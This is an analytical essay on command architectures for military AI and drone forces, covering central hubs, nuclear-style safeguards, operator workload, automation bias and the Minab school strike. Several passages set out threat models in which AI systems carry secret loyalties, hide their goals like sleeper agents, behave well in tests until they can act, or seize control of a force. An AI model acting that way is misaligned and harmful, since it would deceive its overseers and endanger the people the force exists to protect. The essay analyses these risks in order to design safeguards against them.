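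The head of an AI company who had replaced most of the staff with AI systems could also tell those systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him or her. That generation could do the same to its successors, including the ones that the armed forces eventually buy. Researchers have already demonstrated "sleeper agents", AI models that hide their real goals until they can act on them. This makes secret loyalty plausible, but it is far from showing that somebody could get a disloyal weapon past a military's checks.

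A hub would make a secret loyalty more useful to a plotter. A planner with a hidden loyalty could misuse drones from any manufacturer, even if the drones' software had no such loyalty. Without a hub, the plotter would have to corrupt the software of enough separate platforms, which would be hard if they came from several suppliers. Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy military AI from more than one provider and let no single person direct enough of it to stage a coup.

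That limit may have to be low. According to Forethought's coup report, a few battalions have been enough for past coups when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. In a force of 1,000 drones, far fewer than 600 could then be decisive. But those battalions were made up of human soldiers who went along with the coups, so the ability to refuse has not always prevented them. A defender of Torges could answer that the plotters had to recruit those soldiers, any of whom could have given the plot away. Someone who could order a coup through a hub would have far fewer people to recruit.

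Torges also sees little in American law to prevent this. The president may restructure the operational chain of command and give direct orders to any officer, and Torges finds no apparent legal barrier to giving the president a personal terminal for any weapon system. Advisers could object but would eventually have to comply. Succession rules create another danger. An autonomous force needs a successor ready in case its commander dies, and the people next in line would have a motive to remove the commander, since they would inherit the whole force without needing anybody's support.

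But the drones alone would probably not be enough. They could destroy a loyal battalion or threaten a parliament, but somebody would have to arrest ministers, run the ministries and pay the police. Davidson and colleagues assume AI could do this work too, because they consider systems that surpass top human experts and can control robots. They note that people disagree widely about when such AI will arrive, though many researchers and industry leaders find it plausible within five or ten years. Until then, a plotter who controlled the hub would still need many willing people after the first day.

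### A misaligned system in the hub

The software that runs the hub might be misaligned. An AI system with hostile aims that ran in an ordinary data centre would have to hack into military networks, persuade people to help it or acquire weapons. A misaligned planner in the hub would already have access to every platform, up-to-date information on where everything was, and a staff who expected it to issue orders. It would also not need to coordinate with copies of itself in a thousand drones.

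Even so, it could take power only if several other things were true:

1. The planner has aims its operators did not intend, and seizing control would serve them.
2. It behaves well in tests and exercises until it has a real opportunity.
3. Weapons fire on its orders, without a person or a separate gate to block them.
4. It commands a decisive share of the force, even after the rest of the armed forces respond.
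5. Its operators cannot cut it off in time.
6. It can keep the platforms supplied with fuel, ammunition and spare parts after the first attack.

A single hub for a whole force makes the fourth condition much more likely, and if the hub has no separate gate, it also meets the third. It does not make the first two more likely, since they depend on how developers trained and tested the planner. According to Torges, making sure that a system does not covertly pursue its own goals is an unsolved problem. That is a good reason to take the first condition seriously, but not evidence that a particular planner would meet it. The last condition may be the hardest to meet while armies rely on people to drive supply trucks and repair aircraft.

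The planner could also do great harm without any aims of its own. In *What Self-Driving Car Operations Can Teach Us About Incorporating AI into Weapons*, Cummings (2026) expects AI in weapons to have the same reliability problems as self-driving cars, including poor handling of uncertainty, flawed planning, and faults that stay hidden until particular conditions trigger them. A planner with a hidden fault could give 1,000 drones the same wrong order. Its operators would probably have a better chance of stopping it than of stopping a misaligned planner, because it would not try to conceal what it was doing.

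The insider and the misaligned system could also be present at the same time. Davidson and colleagues consider a leader who stages a coup with AI systems that only seem loyal. The coup might succeed until the AI systems took power from the leader, who would have helped remove the people who could have stopped the AI.

*The Singleton Paradox* (Zweibelson, 2023) discusses an AI with a much larger role than a hub, a "singleton" that could make the central decisions for whole organizations or even societies. Zweibelson thinks it could either free the world from war or trigger a catastrophic new one. If people deliberately gave an AI this role, it would not need to hide its aims or seize anything, so an argument about takeover would cover only some of the risk.

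### Who oversees the overseers

The argument for a hub assumes that investigators can inspect its log freely, which depends on who has power over the investigators. In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) followed six AI systems in six countries through ten stages, from conception to their present state, to learn which features help officials act in authoritarian ways under any kind of government. They consider a system more centralized the more executive authorities control it and the more data sources it draws on.

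By this measure, the most centralized systems were a policing platform in Xinjiang, in western China, and Sfera, which uses facial recognition to take payments on the Moscow metro. Sania and colleagues argue that oversight of a centralized system is easier to capture because fewer institutions can veto or restrain the system. Russia's law on biometric data exempts intelligence and law enforcement bodies from its limits. By 2022, Sfera had led to the detention of 141 Moscow residents for taking part in protests.

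Lavender, which recommended people for Israeli forces to attack in Gaza, was the only military system among the six. The Israeli military said analysts checked the recommendations against international law, but investigative reports that Sania and colleagues cite found that analysts spent about 20 seconds on each one and checked only that the target was male. This is poor evidence against centralization, because hurried analysts at ten separate desks could have skipped the same checks.

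Sania and colleagues also found problems with fragmented systems. Flock Safety, an American company, makes cameras that read number plates in more than 6,000 cities. Businesses, private citizens and homeowners' associations own much of the data, which police can often search. The company cannot detect when users abuse the system, and nobody has clear responsibility for it. Because no central body decides whether the network should exist, it has been harder to regulate and would be harder to dismantle. Of the six systems, officials have formally shut down only SlimmeCheck, a welfare-fraud detector that Amsterdam built for itself and dropped after bias audits.

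These findings suggest that investigators who answer to the hub's commander may not be much of a check, however good the log is. But a defence ministry might find it harder to withdraw armed drones that many units, contractors and allies had bought separately. The evidence for both points is thin. None of the systems studied was a battle manager, and the finding about dismantling fragmented systems rests on one private camera network. Governments with few checks on their power may also be the ones that build centralized systems, in which case centralization did not cause the weak oversight.

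### The military case for independent platforms

Armies had reasons to disperse command long before AI, because enemies try to find command posts and destroy or jam them. A force that depends on one hub gives them an obvious target. Suppose an enemy faces 1,000 drones and has three missiles, each with a 50% chance of destroying its target. If one undefended hub assigns all the drones' tasks and the enemy fires all three missiles at it, the enemy has an 87.5% chance (1 − 0.5³) of destroying it, in which case all 1,000 drones lose their source of tasks. If ten controllers each direct 100 drones and the enemy fires one missile at each of three controllers, it destroys 1.5 controllers on average, and 150 drones lose theirs. If the drones operate independently, the missiles destroy 1.5 drones on average. A real hub would have defences and backups, so these figures exaggerate the difference.

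RAND Europe found that attacks on command systems are most likely to disrupt forces that depend on constant coordination, although redundancy reduces the effect. It also found that resilient, distributed command can strengthen deterrence by helping a country defend itself. But a government that doubts that its command system and its ability to retaliate would survive an attack has a reason to strike first.

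RAND Europe did not recommend independent platforms, however. Distributed command can mean several human command posts in different places. RAND Europe warned that dependence on commercial suppliers, opaque automation and pressure to decide faster might outweigh the benefits of distributed command, and it wanted personnel to keep the skills to operate when their systems degrade. *The Machine Staff* points out that AI can also help disperse human command by allowing smaller staffs, which are easier to move and hide and emit fewer radio signals.

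The argument for independence is strongest where jamming is heavy. A drone that needs a new task every few minutes is useless when it is cut off, while an independent drone can continue its mission. A War on the Rocks essay about commanding AI proposes a way for commanders to come to trust such machines. The Pentagon would give agents a commander's intent, test them on real missions and judge them by how they perform when cut off from command. The essay's writer learned mission command in the military and runs dozens of AI agents at home as a hobby.

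Such a record could be hard to interpret. In the METR results the essay cites, Claude Mythos Preview solved a 30-hour robotics task in all six attempts but failed twice at a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved. A commander who had seen a drone handle difficult missions could not safely assume it would handle easy ones.

Dispersal also limits the harm when something goes wrong, because one faulty drone can do only as much damage as its fuel, range and ammunition allow. It might kill a dozen people at a checkpoint, which would be a serious disaster, but investigators could treat it much like an explosion at a chemical plant, looking for the fault and grounding other drones of that type. Torges also thinks a single compromised drone does not pose a large risk, whereas a single stolen nuclear weapon could be catastrophic. He sees the danger in the layer that commands the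 drones. The comparison with an industrial accident fails if the drone hits something like a nuclear early-warning radar, or if the other drones share the fault and fail at the same time.

### The price of dispersal

Independent drones also react to one another and to the enemy's drones. If each drone fires at anything that seems to be attacking its neighbours, and each shot prompts an average of r further shots, one mistaken shot leads to an average total of 1 + r + r² + … shots, which equals 1/(1 − r) when r is less than 1. The average total is two shots when r is 0.5 and ten when r is 0.9. If r is 1 or more, the average has no limit, and the shooting may go on until the drones run out of ammunition or targets.

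The value of r depends on how many drones are within range and on the software of both sides, so each drone could meet its specification while the group behaved disastrously. Verbruggen pointed out this gap in the testing of decentralized swarms. A country could test large groups of its own drones, but not against the enemy's real software before a war.

If the drones reported to a hub, somebody there might see the shooting spread and order a halt. If they fought separately, nobody might have the whole picture until afterwards. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), which asks Congress to set a legal minimum of human involvement in decisions to kill, accepts that autonomy is valuable where an enemy blocks communications. But ARI notes that a human fail-safe is inherently lacking in those conditions, and that the technical weaknesses of current AI models are most dangerous there.

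Jamming would also cut off drones controlled by a hub, but if their authorizations expired, they would soon stop attacking and might lose the battle. Independent drones could win it, but they could also continue a fight that neither government wanted.

The other side might not recognize an accident either. RAND Europe found that democracies often favour distributed authority, while more centralized states may place more value on tightly controlled, automated decision chains, and that these differences can lead states to misread each other's intentions. A government whose own drones fire only on orders from the top might assume an enemy's do too. It could then respond to a fault in one drone as if the enemy had ordered an attack.

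## The argument for dividing command into layers, as with nuclear weapons

A compromised hub could turn a whole force on its owners, while a thousand independent drones could go on fighting after both governments wanted to stop. One way to avoid both dangers is to let one level plan for the whole force and give other levels the power to refuse. Sociologists and engineers debated a version of this idea after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant, and nuclear-armed states have built parts of it into their weapons.

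### Central and dispersed authority

*Normal Accidents* (1984), by the sociologist Charles Perrow, describes systems in which small failures combine into disasters. At Three Mile Island, operators could easily have handled any one of the four failures that occurred. Together, the failures produced readings that were correct but misleading, and the operators made matters worse by following their training.

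In *Accidents, Normal*, a later encyclopedia entry, Perrow traces such accidents to two properties. The first is complexity, which means that the parts of a system affect one another in ways the designers did not foresee. The second is tight coupling, which means that there is little slack, so one failure quickly sets off the next. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, while a university is complex but loosely coupled, because a dean can reverse a mistaken decision. Nuclear plants have both properties, and Perrow lists weapon systems alongside them.

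Tight coupling calls for central decisions, because events move fast and only people at the top can see the whole system. But complexity means that decisions also need to be dispersed among people close to the equipment, since only they can make sense of an odd combination of small faults. Perrow thought it difficult, and perhaps impossible, for a system to be centralized and decentralized at once. He found that managers of risky systems usually leaned towards centralization, and he saw no clear solution except a massive and inefficient redesign.

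The hypothetical force of 1,000 drones has the same problem. If 100 of them start attacking the wrong target, someone who can see the whole force has to hold back the other 900 within minutes. But a sergeant beside the road may be the only person who can see that the convoy on the hub's display is a line of refugees on tractors.

Karl Weick, an organizational psychologist, replied in 1987 to Perrow's claim, which he later recalled in *Organizing for Reliability* had "encouraged counterpoint". Weick argued that an organization can centralize the premises of its decisions and leave the decisions to people on the spot. If training and culture give everyone the same assumptions, people who act alone will still act in compatible ways. His examples came from air traffic control and NASA, according to PSNet's *Organizational culture as a source of high reliability* (2019), a short summary of his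 article. Denison (1989) cites him for the view that internalized values coordinate people better than explicit rules do.

Mission command works in much the same way. According to *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, U.S. Army doctrine lets subordinates make decisions within limits set by the commander's intent, and requires everyone from squad leaders up to share a common ethos.

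Weick also thought that an organization's people had to be as complex as the technology they ran. A group of 1,000 drones with identical code shares every premise, which might seem to suit his reply, but identical copies add no variety. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) make a similar point about human commanders in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*. They argue that when everybody relies on the same models, people lose the differences in thinking that would let somebody notice what those models miss.

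Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, criticize both Perrow and the high-reliability school, the researchers who took up ideas like Weick's. That school studied air traffic control and peacetime aircraft carriers, which have plenty of slack because controllers keep aircraft well apart and a carrier can delay a landing. The good record of these systems therefore does not refute Perrow. But Perrow was too pessimistic, because the only remedy he considered was redundancy, which adds complexity. Designers can also loosen the links between parts or fit interlocks, which prevent an action until some condition holds.

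On a carrier, even the lowest-ranking sailor can abort a landing. Dulac and colleagues point out that the sailor cannot order a pilot to land, and that the conditions for aborting are fairly simple. This suggests a partial answer to Perrow, which is to centralize the authority to start an action and disperse the authority to stop it. Aborting a landing in peacetime does little harm, since the pilot can usually go round and try again, but an army that aborts a strike may lose the target or the battle.

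### Obeying only genuine orders

Torges takes three kinds of safeguard from nuclear command. Integrity of command means the force acts only on genuine orders. Containment means no single node can reach too much of the force. Soundness of command means orders from the top are checked, either by requiring more than one party to agree to commit the force or by letting units further down refuse on narrow grounds such as illegality.

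In the United States, integrity of command works roughly like this:

1. The president reads out a code from a card, which proves to the Pentagon's command centre who is speaking.
2. The centre sends an encrypted message to the crews who hold the weapons.
3. The crews compare codes in the message with sealed codes from their safe.
4. For weapons such as bombs, somebody also has to enter an unlocking code into the weapon itself.

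The device that takes this last code is a permissive action link, a lock in the circuit that arms the warhead. Without the right code the circuit stays open, and too many wrong guesses disable the weapon. The United States began fitting these locks in the early 1960s, largely out of concern about weapons it had stationed with allied forces in Europe. Engineers placed the lock deep inside the weapon so a thief could not simply wire around it.

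A drone force could do the same with digital signatures. Every order would carry a number, a time limit and a signature that only the holder of a secret key can produce. Before the drone could release its weapon, a separate chip on board would check that the signature was valid, that the time limit had not passed and that the drone had not already carried out an order with that number. Without the last check, an enemy could record a genuine order and reuse it. The drone needs only a public key to check signatures, so an enemy who captured it would not learn how to forge orders.

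Signatures protect the force against an enemy who imitates the hub, but not against one who controls a planner that holds the secret key. The separate gate should therefore hold the key. Even then, a valid signature, like an unlocking code, shows only who gave an order, not whether the order is wise.

### Limiting what one controller can reach

The American land-based missile force shows how containment works. Two officers in an underground launch centre are responsible for ten Minuteman missiles, and a squadron has five centres and fifty missiles. A launch command from one centre does not normally fire anything at once. A second centre has to send the same command, and any other centre in the squadron can cancel a command that arrives alone. Two rogue officers would therefore need help from another crew, and even then the two crews could not launch missiles outside their squadron.

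The same boundaries can also contain faults. In October 2010 an equipment fault at one launch centre in Wyoming disrupted communication with all fifty missiles in its squadron for most of an hour, but did not affect the 400 or so missiles in other squadrons. Having five launch centres gave little protection inside the squadron, because the fault spread along the links between them.

In the drone force, the hub could plan for all 1,000 drones but would send its plan as proposals to ten group controllers, each holding the signing key for its own 100 drones. An attacker who took over the hub could propose 1,000 attacks but could not sign them, and would have to compromise six controllers to command 600 drones. A mistaken or malicious plan could still get through if the controllers signed whatever arrived, so each would need its own grounds for rejecting a proposal.

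Commanders could also limit how fast the force can act. Suppose a gate allows 50 attacks an hour unless headquarters raises the limit. An intruder who took over the planner would need twelve hours to launch 600 attacks, which would give people time to notice. But in a real offensive an army might want 300 attacks in ten minutes, so somebody would need the power to raise the limit, and an intruder might try to bribe or impersonate that person.

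Torges's containment also requires that the nodes have no single vulnerability in common. Dulac and colleagues describe a three-engined airliner that lost oil pressure in all three engines because mechanics had left the same seals out of each one. Ten group controllers running the same software would likewise share any flaw in it. The United States keeps nuclear weapons in silos, on submarines and on bombers, so one flaw is unlikely to disable them all. It chose that variety mainly to make sure that it could always retaliate. A drone force would also need variety so that one flaw could not turn all of its weapons against it at once.

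### Letting a second party refuse

Under the two-person rule, nobody may handle or launch a nuclear weapon alone. In a Minuteman launch centre, each officer has their own lock on the safe that holds the launch keys and sealed codes. The officers check a launch order separately and must agree that it is valid. They then turn their keys at the same moment, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both.

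The rule is the closest nuclear practice comes to checking whether an order is sound, but it applies to the officers who carry out the order, not to the president who gives it. The two officers check whether the order is genuine, not whether the country should launch missiles, and nobody has to agree with the president's decision. In China, too, one person holds this power. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, the authority to launch rests solely with the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also leads the Communist Party.

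American officials have improvised a check on the president at least once. In 1974, during the last days of Richard Nixon's presidency, the defence secretary, James Schlesinger, reportedly told commanders to consult him before they acted on unusual orders from the White House. He probably did not have the legal power to stop such orders.

A drone force could apply the two-person rule higher up the chain of command. An order to commit more than 100 drones might need signatures from two of three people, such as the operational commander, a senior defence ministry official and a military judge. If, to use invented figures, each independently had a 1% chance of being corrupt or compromised and a 90% chance of being reachable in an emergency, the chance that at least two were corrupt or compromised would be about 0.03%, compared with 1% for a single commander. The chance that at least two were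 reachable would be about 97%, compared with 90%.

These figures hold only if the three people decide independently, which is hard to arrange when they work for the same government. A president who can dismiss all three will do so before attempting a coup. If all three look at the same display, they will all be misled if it shows a false picture.

The other way to secure soundness is to let machines further down the chain of command block an order. Each drone could carry a short list of attacks that it will refuse to make no matter who signs the order, such as attacks on hospitals or on its own country's parliament. Like the sailor on the carrier, the drone could only abort. The list would restore a little of the friction that automation removes, but a soldier can also recognize atrocities that nobody thought to list.

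A rule that blocks attacks may also be wrong. Dulac and colleagues note that most accidents involving software come from mistaken requirements, and the software does exactly what its programmers intended. A drone that could never attack inside its own capital would be useless against invaders there. Somebody therefore needs the power to change the rule. If the commander has that power, the rule will not stop a coup by the commander. If a court or parliament has it, the change may come too late, or the enemy may have captured the people who must approve it.

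### The false alarms of June 1980

A second party helps only if it has some other way of learning what is happening. The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) watches for missile attacks from its base in Colorado and passes warnings to other headquarters. Early on 3 June 1980, screens at Strategic Air Command in Nebraska, which controlled America's bombers and land-based missiles, showed two missiles approaching from submarines. Within seconds the number rose. Officers telephoned NORAD, whose staff had seen no sign of a launch. Strategic Air Command still sent its bomber crews to their aircraft with orders to start the engines, and an airborne command post took off in the Pacific. Screens at the Pentagon also showed an attack, but with different numbers of missiles.

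Officers compared the displays with reports from the satellites and radars, concluded that there was no attack, and stood the crews down. The false warning came back three days later. Engineers traced it to a failed chip, worth less than a dollar, in a computer that relayed messages from NORAD. To keep the lines open, the computer constantly sent messages in the format of a real warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The faulty chip sometimes put a 2 in place of a zero.

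The sensors were working the whole time, and the alarm ended because people could check on them without going through the faulty computer. A second officer looking only at another screen on the same line would have confirmed the attack. At Three Mile Island, too, Perrow says a complete meltdown was prevented by someone who arrived about two hours into the accident and saw it with fresh eyes.

Suppose a drone hub reports a false mass attack once a year, and a separate network of radars wrongly confirms one such report in 1,000. A force that waits for both would act on a false alarm about once in 1,000 years. But if the two share a component whose failure misleads both in one of every 20 false reports, the force would act on a false alarm about once in 20 years, and more accurate radars would barely change that. A group controller should therefore take some of its evidence straight from its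 own sensors, even though the hub's fused picture is usually better.

The US government's 2022 nuclear strategy covers the information behind a nuclear decision as well as the decision itself. It promised a human in the loop for actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, Pranay Vaddi, who handled arms control at the National Security Council, contrasts this with the simpler statement that Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made in 2024, which he would not call an agreement. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, says in the same discussion that AI would greatly help early warning and that the restriction should cover only the decision to use the weapons. If the restriction were that narrow, a person would still need a way to check the warning without relying on the AI.

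### Few warheads, many drones

A crew in a missile silo may go a whole career without receiving a real launch order, but a drone force at war might make thousands of attacks a day. If each of 1,000 drones proposes three attacks daily and a pair of reviewers spends two minutes on each, the work takes 200 person-hours, or 25 people on eight-hour shifts. An army could staff that, but if 300 proposals arrive in the same five minutes, it would need 120 pairs working at once to keep up.

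Repetition can also make a second check less careful. Military Times' *The military's fabled 'human in the loop' for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026), an opinion article, describes the Therac-25, a 1980s radiation machine that often stopped with obscure error messages. Operators pressed P to proceed dozens or even hundreds of times a day. The machine gave six patients overdoses, three of them fatal, and in one case the operator restarted it several times without knowing that each restart delivered another overdose. Two officers would probably take a once-in-a-lifetime nuclear launch decision seriously, but they may start approving attacks by habit if they face 300 in a shift.

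It makes sense to require a second person's approval only for rare decisions, such as committing a large part of the force or opening a new area to attack, and to leave individual attacks to signatures and simple gates. Rob Maness, a retired Air Force colonel who wrote nuclear war plans, argues in Townhall that the most dangerous AI systems need audit trails and "dual control where the harm is irreversible". That test is too broad for weapons, since every death is irreversible. The number of drones committed would be a more workable trigger for dual control, although a small attack on a nuclear early-warning radar could matter more than a large one on a supply depot.

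Drones are in some ways easier to protect than nuclear weapons. One stolen drone can do far less harm than one stolen warhead, so a modest lock may be enough if no single key opens them all. But nuclear weapons change slowly, and their targets are mostly fixed in advance. A drone force receives frequent software updates, any of which could introduce a flaw that bypasses the locks, and it attacks moving targets that can't be listed beforehand.

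Nuclear command is also a less reassuring model than it might seem from its locks. According to the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, the U.S. Air Force alone owns more than 100 nuclear command systems, and even the fullest descriptions leave out many other networks that matter to them. Perrow reports that the political scientist Scott Sagan compared both theories of accidents with the record of America's nuclear forces and found the high-reliability theory inadequate. Training was ineffective, and the organizations often failed to learn from accidents because of their own interests. Sagan also argued that extra safety devices may do more harm than good. No nuclear weapon has gone off by accident, but luck may be part of the reason.

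### Always and never

Designers of nuclear weapons want them always to work when a legitimate order arrives and never to work otherwise. The political scientist Peter Feaver called this the always/never dilemma, because most measures that help one aim harm the other. A coded lock that stops a thief from using a weapon may also stop a crew that never receives the codes. If only the president can release the weapons, an enemy might prevent retaliation by killing the president. If colonels can release them too, more people might do so wrongly. The Soviet Union built a partly automated system, known as Perimeter or Dead Hand, to make retaliation possible even after an attack had killed its leaders.

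Guerra (2025), in *Modernizing Arms Control*, expects AI to make nuclear command more efficient, but also to give people less time to decide and encourage them to trust machines too much.

In a drone force, the dilemma depends on where the checks are made. Suppose an attack has to pass three independent checks, each of which wrongly blocks 1% of legitimate orders and wrongly passes 1% of illegitimate ones. Only one illegitimate order in a million gets through all three, and about 3% of legitimate ones are blocked. If every drone runs its own checks, about 30 of every 1,000 legitimate attacks fail. If the whole force depends on one set of checks at the hub, there is a 3% chance that no drone fires. An army can tolerate losing 30 drones, so it can put stricter checks on each drone than on a nuclear missile. But the one-in-a-million figure assumes that the three checks fail independently, and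 an enemy who knows what triggers a refusal could make many drones refuse at once, for instance by painting hospital markings on its trucks.

Torges thinks commanders have good reason to accept integrity of command and containment, because both keep control of the force in their hands. They often resist soundness of command because it limits what they can do, and it usually needs their consent. The nuclear record broadly fits this, with strict controls on crews and few on presidents, but commanders below the president may resist integrity of command too. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, claimed that Strategic Air Command disliked the unlocking codes that Washington had imposed and for years set them all to zero. The Air Force has denied that launching a missile ever depended on such a code. If Blair was right, generals resisted integrity of command for the same reason that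 a president might resist soundness, because a lock that the president controls limits a general's authority.

Commanders might accept some downstream refusals, since nobody wants to bomb their own troops because of a faulty display. A gate that blocks attacks on friendly positions protects the commander from error, much as the sailor who aborts a landing protects the captain. But a legislature would probably have to impose a gate that blocks attacks on parliament, because that gate protects other people from the commander, and it would have to do so before the force was large enough to threaten the legislature.

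## Can people at a hub supervise what it does?

A gate that blocks attacks on a parliament can work without anybody watching it. But most of the other checks in a layered command, and nearly all of the case for a single hub, depend on people having time to consider what the software proposes. How much time they have can be partly calculated.

### How many drones one person can run

Engineers use the term fan-out for the number of robots one person can handle at once. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human-Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, calculated fan-out from neglect time and interaction time. Neglect time is how long a robot can go without attention before its work falls below an acceptable standard. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to bring its work back up to that standard.

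fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Suppose a drone can go five minutes without attention and then needs 30 seconds of it. One operator can run 300/30 + 1 = 11 drones, where the 1 is the drone the operator is attending to while the other ten run unattended, so a force of 1,000 needs 91 operators.

Eleven such drones is a ceiling, because an operator running that many is busy every second. In *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles*, Cummings and Guerlain (2007) had 42 U.S. Navy personnel each supervise 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles, redirecting them in flight while doing other tasks. With 16, people performed worse on three measures and lost track of the situation. Cummings and Guerlain suggested that performance drops once people are busy more than about 70% of the time. If that limit holds for the drones, one operator can run only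 7 of them and the force needs 143 operators. The formula also doesn't account for queues. If all 11 drones need help at the same moment, the last one waits five minutes.

Better software lengthens the neglect time. If a drone could go an hour unattended, the fan-out would rise to 121 and the number of operators would fall to nine. A field test partly supports this optimism. In *Can a Single Human Supervise a Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) measured the workload of a commander who directed a mixed swarm at a U.S. Army urban training site, in a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The commander's estimated workload often crossed the overload threshold, but the commander still completed the missions. At 100 robots per person, ten people could run 1,000 drones. However, the missions were exercises, and the commander did not have to decide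 whether real people were lawful targets.

A hub's software deals with the drones, so the workload of its staff depends on how many proposals need a person's judgement rather than on how many drones there are. Ten drones that each propose an attack every minute would give staff more to do than 1,000 drones on patrol.

### Review time in the Iran campaign

The best public figures on the pace of such proposals come from the American air campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times, reported that the campaign hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, calls this ten times what was possible before Maven.

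Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, cite a Washington Post report from the first week of the war for a slightly different claim, that Maven generated and prioritized about 1,000 targets in that time, not all of which were necessarily struck. They also give a figure of 5,000 targets in a single day, from *Project Maven*, a book by the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson.

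A normal day is unlikely to involve 5,000 strikes. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, the White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days, or about 342 a day. Al-Monitor (2026) cites a CSIS estimate that the campaign had settled at 300 to 500 a day after three weeks. The 5,000 figure is probably how many targets the system can process, but it is still useful for testing how much work a hub's staff could face.

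| Targets a day | Ten minutes' review each | One minute each | 20 seconds each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 342 (campaign average) | 57 person-hours | 6 | 2 |
| 1,000 (first day) | 167 | 17 | 6 |
| 5,000 (claimed for Maven) | 833 | 83 | 28 |

The last column uses the time that analysts reportedly spent on each recommendation from Israel's Lavender system.

At the highest claimed pace, 5,000 targets a day, spending ten minutes on each would take 833 person-hours, or 105 people working eight-hour shifts. A large headquarters could find that many. Staffing becomes harder if several specialists have to review each target. If an intelligence analyst, an imagery specialist, a targeting officer and a lawyer each took ten minutes, the reviews would need 417 people a day.

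Armed forces buy this software partly so they need fewer people. In exercises, according to Republic World's *Maven Smart System Explained*, 20 people using Maven did targeting work that had once taken 2,000. NDTV's *When Death Strikes 900 Times In 12 Hours* describes a goal of sorting 1,000 objects into friend or foe within an hour. If 20 people split that work, each would have 72 seconds per object.

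Palantir's own account implies a similar pace. In an interview replayed in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*, its chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said that 50 to 100 people spent six months preparing about 1,000 targets for the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In the Iran war, he said, one person did the equivalent work for about 2,000 targets in two weeks. That is about two and a half minutes per target if the person worked 40-hour weeks, or five if they worked twelve hours every day. Sankar was promoting his company's product, and other people must also have worked on those targets.

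An air force can prepare its opening strikes for months and spread the review over that time, so a fast first day does not prove that reviewers were rushed. Airwars, a group that tracks civilian casualties, notes that Israel claimed 1,600 Hezbollah targets in 24 hours in September 2024, then 280 in a day later that week. But officials who described the Pentagon's internal inquiry to Bloomberg said that the administration's demand for an overwhelming assault on Iran had shortened the time for finalizing targets before the attack. They said staff used to take hours to draw up target lists, and that this had taken several minutes with Maven. They gave no figure for how long anyone spent checking a single target.

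### The school at Minab

That inquiry concerns a strike on the first day, when two Tomahawk missiles hit a school in the southern town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a Revolutionary Guard compound, and the main intelligence database still listed the site as a compound. By 2017 walls separated the school from the base, and a satellite image from 2018 shows a soccer pitch and play markings. One analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the database that informs targeting.

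The site went into Maven with the other candidates under its old classification and came out as a recommended target for the first day. The officials told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff had relied too much on Maven and had expected it to flag stale intelligence, though it is unclear why. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had also dismantled most of the Pentagon's units for preventing civilian harm, which cut Central Command's team from ten people to one, and nobody from that team reviewed the site.

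CNN's sources gave a somewhat different account, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). They said the Pentagon's target-development platform did contain alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored them to save time. Both accounts could be true if different people worked at different stages. But they call for different remedies, either adding warnings to the software or having commanders ensure that officials heed them.

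The case supports both sides of the argument about hubs. If one system had held all the intelligence, the 2019 note might have reached the people choosing targets. But everyone who relied on the shared record inherited its mistake. A reviewer with ten minutes and a recent photograph would probably have seen the soccer pitch, although the officials could not say whether a civilian-harm review would have flagged the problem.

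David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The Pentagon had not yet published its inquiry. If Petraeus is right, the strike had the human approval that defenders of these systems usually cite, but the person who approved it had the wrong description of the building.

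Since then Palantir has added software that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and looks for inconsistencies that human reviewers missed. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it had already caught some. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* reports that Central Command also tightened its procedures. Software can compare more records than a tired officer can, but it needs access to the conflicting record. A check that read only the main database would have wrongly confirmed that the school was a base.

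### Deference to machine advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough scrutiny. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had students monitor gauges in a simulated flight, some with an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event, students using it responded only 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without an aid. When the aid gave wrong advice, students followed it in about 65% of cases, even though reliable instruments showed that it was wrong.

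Targeting officers may not behave like students, but the size of the effect matters for a hub. Suppose that 2% of 5,000 proposed targets, or 100, are wrong (the error rate is invented). Reviewers who caught 97 of them would let three through, while reviewers who followed bad advice 65% of the time would let 65 through.

Knowledge of AI seems to change how much people defer to it. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a person or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Automation bias appeared among those who knew a little, then levelled off among those who knew most. Giving military staff a short course on a new system might therefore increase their automation bias. The participants were members of the public and nobody's life depended on their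 answers, so it is uncertain how far the findings apply to trained officers.

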